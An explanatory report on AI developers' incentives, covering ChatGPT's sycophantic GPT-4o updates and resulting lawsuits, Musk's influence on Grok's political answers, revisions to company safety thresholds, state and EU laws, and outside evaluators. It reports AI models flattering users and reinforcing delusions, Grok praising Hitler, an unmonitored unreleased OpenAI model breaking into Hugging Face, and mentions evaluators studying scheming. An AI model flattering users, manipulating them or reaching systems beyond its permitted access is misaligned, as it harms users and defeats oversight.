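In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional beliefs. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

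The goal shows that growth mattered a great deal to the people running ChatGPT, but not that anybody changed a reward signal to reach it. A company can also get more daily users with new features, lower prices or a better app, and no employee quoted by the Times linked the memo to training.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company watches how many people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI's own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a reason to doubt this. In late 2024 they ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. But the company can't tell from a high return rate alone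 whether ChatGPT is helping the people who come back or whether they are getting worse.

Lambert pointed out that longer use raises OpenAI's costs, though he also thought the company had to protect its lead in usage. A firm that sells subscriptions therefore has less reason than a social network to hold people's attention for hours, but advertising could strengthen the motive. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said they would not influence the answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. The latter is compatible with Turley's goal, since a person can open ChatGPT every day for only a few minutes.

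### Lawsuits and the end of GPT-4o

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death that April. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied the allegations and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. In early 2026 a California judge combined 13 suits that involved suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

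In June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, four days after the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Eight states sued in October. They treat sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In November, Oregon sued for at least $2 billion, alleging that OpenAI had "deliberately engineered" ChatGPT to hook users, partly by telling them what they wanted to hear (Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit*, 2026).

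Oregon's word "deliberately" goes further than the public record of April 2025, which shows that staff rewarded user approval too strongly and that decision-makers overrode a warning. Oregon also has a financial reason to use the word, because it is seeking a civil penalty for each wilful violation of its trade law.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. It said publicly that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day. In internal meetings, officials also said they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, people briefed on the decision told the Journal. Staff had credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, but most users had moved on by the time the company retired it. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Syracuse University researcher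 who found clear emotional attachment to the model in about 27 per cent of posts from the campaign to keep it.

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. It also says that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. Outside researchers also found improvement. A team from City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

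Over the same period, ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to more than 900 million. It might have grown faster with a more flattering model, as Turley evidently feared, but its growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forced OpenAI to make its model flatter users.

### Growth, a missing test or a misread number

A growth incentive explains much of this sequence. It fits the launch that relied on users' reactions, the return to GG, the revival of GPT-4o for paying customers and the Code Orange memo, but it fits GPT-5 poorly. OpenAI made its default model less validating in August, before the Raines sued later that month, and kept it as the default when users complained.

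Lambert thinks too many people have attributed to malice what was an error in training and evaluation. He had talked to people who train model behaviour at several laboratories, and he wrote that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This can be reconciled with the Times investigation, because at OpenAI the behaviour specialists disliked HH while the product team followed return rates. Researchers can honestly report that none of their immediate colleagues think about retention, even if people on another team do and have more say over the launch.

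OpenAI also admitted that none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so no technical obstacle prevented OpenAI from testing for it. (This doesn't show that Anthropic would have blocked a release because of its test.) Employees told the Times that OpenAI's own test was under way and needed speeding up. The missing test helps explain why HH got as far as it did, but not GG, because by then everyone at the company knew about the flattery. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI had measured daily return for two years before it finished measuring flattery. In the multitask model, a developer with a modest concern for an unscored quality would act this way.

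The remaining explanation is that staff honestly misread their data. OpenAI's first account supports this, since the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People may enjoy flattering answers at first and tire of them later, so a short test on a small group could easily have missed the problem. The quick rollback is also consistent with an honest mistake. But the Model Behavior team had judged the model correctly before launch, so the decision-makers' mistake was trusting the wrong evidence.

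The launch alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a manager who wanted growth and one who wanted a useful product would have seen the same numbers and made the same choice. The decision to keep GG is more informative. It shows that OpenAI was willing to leave hundreds of millions of people using a model with a flaw the company had just apologised for, in exchange for better mathematics, science and coding. Both users and investors value those abilities, so the motive remains mixed. Growth seems the best explanation of why OpenAI put user numbers above the testers' judgement. The testers had only their judgement to rely on because the test was missing. There is little evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users.

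### What post-mortems and insiders can prove

A company's post-mortem is most believable when it admits something that hurts the company. OpenAI gained little by admitting that it had no test for a known problem and had launched despite its own experts' doubts. Its omissions are harder to interpret. OpenAI may have left out the return rate because the number was embarrassing, or because it thought "users liked it" covered the point. It also wrote the account in a few days, so parts of the explanation may be honest mistakes.

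Employees can fill such gaps. If four people with access to the same Slack describe the same message, it almost certainly exists. Employees' accounts of why somebody else made a decision are less reliable. Some of the Times's interviewees spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. By November, staff who had doubted HH in April also had an incentive to remember their warnings as clearer than they had been.

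OpenAI and its critics have opposite interests, so the points they agree on are fairly reliable. Both say that testers had doubts about HH, that the user data looked good, and that OpenAI gave the data more weight. Neither source shows whether OpenAI would have launched HH if people had liked it but hadn't come back more often. The A/B results and the messages from that week might show this, and the attorneys general have demanded records of this kind.

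### Grok and its owner

Some suspect that Elon Musk's opinions, and not only the wish for revenue, have shaped the answers of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promised that Grok would be "maximally truth-seeking", unlike competitors he considers "woke". Grok also answers questions in public on X, the social network he owns.

Most of the evidence concerns Grok's system prompt, which is not a training signal because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Editing the prompt can still change Grok's behaviour within hours, and outsiders can sometimes read it.

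In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that "Elon was not involved at any point". Babuschkin added that the system was working as it should, since outsiders had spotted the line and xAI had removed it. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk, who is from there, had circulated. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* reports that xAI attributed this to "an unauthorized modification". The company promised to publish its prompts.

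Musk may well have known nothing about either change, and an employee could have guessed what he would like without an order. Both changes favoured him or his opinions, while honest errors should sometimes go against him. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Musk intervened openly in the summer, after Grok said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix the chatbot. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 6 July its prompt allowed "politically incorrect" claims, and that Grok now said the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Fortune (2025) reported that another instruction told it to assume that some media information was biased. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it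 offline, according to PolitiFact. On another occasion, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer became "low fertility rates", an issue Musk campaigns on.

The Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under xAI's successive prompts. By 11 July its answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that they had moved left on about a third, mostly social issues such as abortion. A version sold to businesses without the prompts gave much more neutral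 answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Because the reporters compared prompts on xAI's model, the results are good evidence that the prompts caused the shift. The results also show that a few lines of text are a crude way to give a model someone's opinions, since about a third of the answers moved away from Musk's views.

Published prompts don't fully explain how models behave. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions, and *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that the developer Jeremy Howard and others saw the same thing in new conversations. Yet the deployed prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, told the model that on some subjective political questions it could pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts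 by checking Elon Musk's views* summarises the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion that a chain of inferences led Grok to Musk without any instruction to consult him. The prompt began by telling the model that xAI had built it, so it might have taken a question about its own opinion as one about its owner's. xAI later changed the prompt.

Musk also wanted people to use xAI's chatbot more. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, that from May 2025 he promoted a metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people talk to the chatbot. They based the investigation partly on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The company told one of its AI companions to expect users' "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". By the summer, it was also letting its human labellers work on sexual material,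 which they had earlier skipped so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. This change to a training signal seems to have served popularity more than any political view.

The evidence that Musk directly shaped Grok's tone is weaker. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with him, told the Post that he would show her his messages asking xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", slang for bolder and less politically correct. She was in a custody dispute with him at the time, and Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

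Moving Grok to the right could also be good business. Newspapers' political slant partly follows what their readers want, and many X users complain that other chatbots are too progressive. The July 2025 changes look more like the owner's influence than an attempt to attract customers, because they came soon after Musk's personal complaints and one of them matched one of his favourite causes. But some of his complaints began with users' posts, so even these changes partly reflect what users wanted.

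### Measuring Grok's politics in 2026

In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had noticeably changed with the shifting politics of Washington. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers to study how they treat different users. He randomly assigned each simulated user a political identity, which emerged through small talk before the user asked a political question. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Its predecessor, Grok 3, had accommodated both.

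That change in Grok is real, but its cause is unclear. Timoneda points out that a developer can alter political behaviour through training, rater guidelines, a system prompt or a filter, and that outsiders usually can't tell which one caused a change. The result also depends on how researchers define fairness. Vetto, which publishes tests of AI models, had simulated users talk with the models in 54 election-related scenarios of 26 to 30 messages each and graded the models' neutrality against 11 rubrics. It ranked the same Grok 4.3 first, with a pass rate of 72 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57 and GPT-5.5 at 34.

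A test before the November 2026 midterm elections came closer to finding where Grok's political lean comes from. The research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked about each race three times, told the models not to hedge, and let them search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports the counts.

| Answers out of 1,437 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
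|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

News reports said that GPT chose Democrats 97 per cent of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92 per cent. Those figures exclude refusals and minor candidates. When all answers are counted, the shares are 75 and 66 per cent. The researchers used the interface for software developers, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* notes that the consumer versions of both chatbots initially declined to answer the same question.

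Without web search, and with the candidates' names supplied, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 sampled races and picked a Democrat in the other three, while GPT still picked 24 Democrats, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean comes from the model itself and Grok's mostly from what it searches for and where. With search on, 41 per cent of Grok's answers cited X. Each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of text that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so they can't rule out a hidden instruction. GPT's lean is at least as strong as Grok's, and nobody has traced it to an owner's instructions, so a one-sided model is weak evidence that someone wanted it that way.

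Grok also writes Grokipedia, xAI's rival to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a text classifier to compare the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. In February 2026, 89 per cent of the Republican biographies and 53 per cent of the Democratic ones read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Politicians with more conservative voting records in Congress had more conservative-sounding biographies, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Biographies of the most conservative politicians read as further right on Grokipedia and those of the most liberal as further left, as if Grok had written each from the viewpoint of the politician's supporters.

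Koch and Posztos also tested for the owner's influence. In races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000, 27 Republicans' biographies had moved right by 0.172 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. The difference of 0.016 is well within the margin of error (−0.039 to 0.072). The test therefore found no sign that Grokipedia favours candidates Musk funded, though with so few politicians it could have missed a modest effect. It also can't rule out a more general influence. The estimates include a constant shift of 0.067 to the right on top of the stretching, so a politician at the centre of the voting scale (0) also reads as more conservative on Grokipedia, and only those to the left of about −0.3 move left. Koch and Posztos don't know whether another company's model would have written the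 biographies the same way, so the constant shift could come from Musk, from xAI's choice of sources or from a general tendency of language models.

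## How companies' safety thresholds changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy naming the abilities they consider too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer chooses which dangers to look for, writes and runs the tests, decides whether its own launch can go ahead, and can rewrite the policy. A threshold that stops a launch may cost the company months of sales, so the company has a reason to set thresholds high, or to move them when a model gets close. But these policies are public, unlike the weights on reward signals, so outsiders can compare versions.

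### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It made if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. The third set, ASL-3, mainly guards against theft of the model and its use to help with chemical and biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to delay training. The original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

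Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of its revisions. In October 2024 it admitted four lapses. In one, a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. In another, some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step. The omission matters more than the delay, because a model with a dangerous ability can stay under the threshold if the tests don't bring that ability out, even when nobody cheats. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case. It also doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

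In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The old version had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, when it launched Claude Opus 4.

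On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but said it was becoming hard to rule that ability out with confidence. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the promise to pause.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge while slower studies gave no clear answer. Governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped. And a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors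 are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement that Firstpost quotes.

The third reason doesn't quite support the decision, because a company that can't build the required safeguards can still keep a promise to pause. Anthropic was no longer willing to fall behind, which it thought would also be bad for safety. According to TIME, the new policy still commits it to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

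In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a report on overall risk every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

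### What OpenAI stopped measuring

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) rated models from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only two levels, "High" and "Critical". Before release, a "High" model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model needs them during development too.

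The second version also dropped persuasion. OpenAI narrowed its tracking to abilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion didn't qualify and that usage rules and investigations of misuse would deal with it better. Fortune (2025) said the change turned mandatory tests into a voluntary consideration. OpenAI published this version on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The old persuasion tests might not have caught the flattery, since they measured how well a model changed people's opinions.

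OpenAI also moved nuclear risks to a less demanding category, saying that they can't be studied properly without classified information. The revision was stricter in other ways, giving AI self-improvement its own thresholds and, for the first time, setting out safeguards for internal use of models that might be misaligned (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better than the old one, but not much of a commitment, because it is too vague about how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

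### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to respond if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and say publicly that it is adjusting. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

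Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar footnote. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, though it would say so and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 revision, it recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them.

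The reasoning behind these clauses is that one careful company achieves little if a careless one has already released the same capability. But if each company applies this argument separately, the small increases in risk add up. Suppose a reckless developer creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and four others would each add half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each can truthfully say that it barely changes the total, but together they add two points. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because the rival in this example protects very little. The least careful developer influences everyone's standards, much as in the race models.

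None of the three companies appears to have announced that it was using its clause. Anthropic instead removed the promise, which goes further than using the clause would have and doesn't require proof that a rival has misbehaved.

### When models reached the thresholds

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 7 August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* describes a model at that level as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a goal.

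OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. It had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, became mandatory for reinforcement learning on the most capable models. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

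On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating, still citing the 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. The threshold did interrupt work on a flagship model, and OpenAI lost time and computing power as a result. But OpenAI paused only part of the work, although its table of thresholds specified a halt, and it decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough. It had expected to finish revising the framework before any model reached Critical, but the revision was still under way when Astra did.

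Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

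On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amended prospectus for the company's stock-market listing but no separate announcement on its website. A company that wanted to hide the crossing could have waited for clearer data. But declaring it early had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, because no pause follows. Instead, Anthropic plans to keep closer records of AI development, improve security and check more thoroughly for misaligned behaviour. It also recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to put the declaration in the prospectus, since a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits.

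Anthropic delayed its next training run from November to January after raising the safety and security standards it had to meet before starting it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

### Months of testing, then days

A threshold is only useful if staff have time to find out whether a model has crossed it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

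OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published days after the Financial Times report, says the company needs tests that can keep up with more frequent releases and that experts will still do slower "deep dives".

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A week of automated testing can check more than a month of manual work, so the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of care. But some tests can't go faster. Anthropic paid for a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do biological work, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. To avoid falling behind, a developer has to rely on quick tests, which Anthropic itself calls ambiguous.

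Companies can also release a model before publishing safety documentation for it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental.

### Eroded or badly written?

Many outsiders think these changes show that competition weakened safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many of them believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Critics also say that the 2023 policy read as an unconditional promise, regardless of what Anthropic intended.

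Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, makes the opposite case. Before he joined the company, he argued that developers should publish rough commitments early and improve them through use, because one that waited until it could specify everything would have nothing in place when dangerous abilities arrived. He also points out that Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. (He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.)

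His account fits much of the record. In 2023 Anthropic required tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, then found it could not reliably measure that margin. Its later revisions, like OpenAI's, tightened some requirements and loosened others, as would happen if the companies had made honest mistakes in drafting.

| Date | Developer | Change | Effect | Reason given |
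|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests every six months, not three | Looser | Avoids rushed tests |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for state weapons programmes | Tighter | Clarifies when it needs more than ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion removed, nuclear risks downgraded | Looser | Don't fit the new criteria |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Separate thresholds for AI self-improvement | Tighter | A distinct risk, hard to track |
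| May 2025 | Anthropic | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | Called a minor revision |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause promise dropped | Looser | Ambiguous tests, rivals, inactive governments |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Trust can request outside reviews | Tighter | None in its log |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring mandatory in some training | Tighter | More capable models, Hugging Face breach |

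The changes that loosened rules often came just before a rule would have started to constrain the company, as with the changes on insiders in May 2025 and on the pause in February 2026. This timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because a company mostly discovers a rule's faults when it is about to apply it. The way a company fixes those faults is better evidence. The natural fix for an ambiguous threshold is a clearer one, and Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in April 2026 by specifying that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. Ambiguity is a poor reason to remove the consequences of crossing a threshold, and Anthropic's own explanation for removing them was competition.

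The market-pressure account predicts that companies with different owners would adopt similar clauses, as these three did. But no one knows how strong the pressure was, because Anthropic gave up its promise before it had to keep it. The six-week delay in its training schedule suggests that it could tolerate at least a short pause.

### Laws that hold companies to their promises

Three laws have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish a policy, follow it and report accidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce the risks they find.

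| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, by companies with revenue over $500 million | Much the same companies | Models presumed to pose "systemic risk", generally above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test models, assess and reduce risks, secure the model |
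| Accident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who work on safety risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No separate protection | General EU whistleblower law |
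| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

New York's legislature originally passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but cut them when it agreed with the governor to bring the act closer to California's. In Europe, a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

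The laws have changed what companies write in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, defines a serious risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas its voluntary framework sets the bar at thousands of deaths. OpenAI also commits to publishing any important change to the new framework, with its justification, within 30 days. Because the European code covers harmful manipulation, OpenAI has had to restore much of what it removed when it dropped persuasion. But it sets out three tiers of ability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

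A company that is legally required to follow its own policy has a reason to promise less. The three companies can keep an ambitious voluntary policy alongside a more modest one for legal compliance, as OpenAI does. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* complains that it is weaker than the main policy and has no binding commitments for models used only inside the company.

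Vague wording helps companies in the same way. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model rated High for hacking, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework listed. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The framework's requirement doesn't include that condition, but the description of the risk beside it does. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case for civil penalties, so a watchdog can do little more than complain publicly.

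### What a fine is worth

California's full duties apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. For OpenAI, which took in about $13 billion in 2025, $1 million was about 40 minutes of revenue. Three per cent of its revenue would have been $390 million.

The inspection models help show how much the size of a fine matters. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $100 million by skipping a required safeguard and launching earlier, and keeps that money even if a regulator later fines it. If the fine is $390 million, the developer is better off complying once the chance of punishment is above about 26 per cent. If the fine is $1 million, it gains $99 million from skipping the safeguard even if punishment is certain. A prosecutor could count many violations, but would need a hundred to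 cancel the gain.

These sums leave out the other consequences of getting caught, such as bad publicity, lost customers and evidence for lawsuits like those OpenAI faces over sycophancy. Under the California and New York laws, those consequences probably deter companies more than the fines do, which suits laws that mainly produce information. They also depend on somebody noticing a violation, so California's whistleblower rules may matter more than its penalty.

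Federal law could remove the state rules. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and Mowshowitz judged that it would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than doing nothing. The next month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law with compulsory testing and limits on the pace of development. A company under market pressure would ask for rules that bind all competitors. An established company might also ask for a national law so that it could deal with one regulator and help write the rules.

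The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which is a stronger tool than fines. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, a few weeks without European customers could easily cost more than any penalty imposed by California or New York.

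## Outside safety evaluators and their independence

Before OpenAI released Astra, a model it rated Critical for hacking, it agreed to let the nonprofit SecureBio spend five business days testing the model's biology capabilities. According to SecureBio's own disclosure, described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had little power to demand more time, since no law required OpenAI to allow outside testing.

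*Evaluator independence* means that an evaluator does not depend on money, access, jobs or personal ties that the evaluated company controls. A developer can influence an outside evaluator in four main ways: by paying or withholding payment, granting or denying access to its models and offices, allowing or forbidding publication, and offering jobs. An evaluator can be free of one of these influences and still be heavily subject to another.

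### Who tests from outside

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or actions from the people overseeing it. Transluce studies how models behave with different users. The field has a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on independent checks of AI companies.

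Governments run evaluators too. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. These bodies don't need fees from developers, but they usually need their permission to test an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American institute access through voluntary agreements in August 2024. CAISI, the American institute's successor, didn't need Z.ai's permission to assess GLM-5.2 because the model is open-weight.

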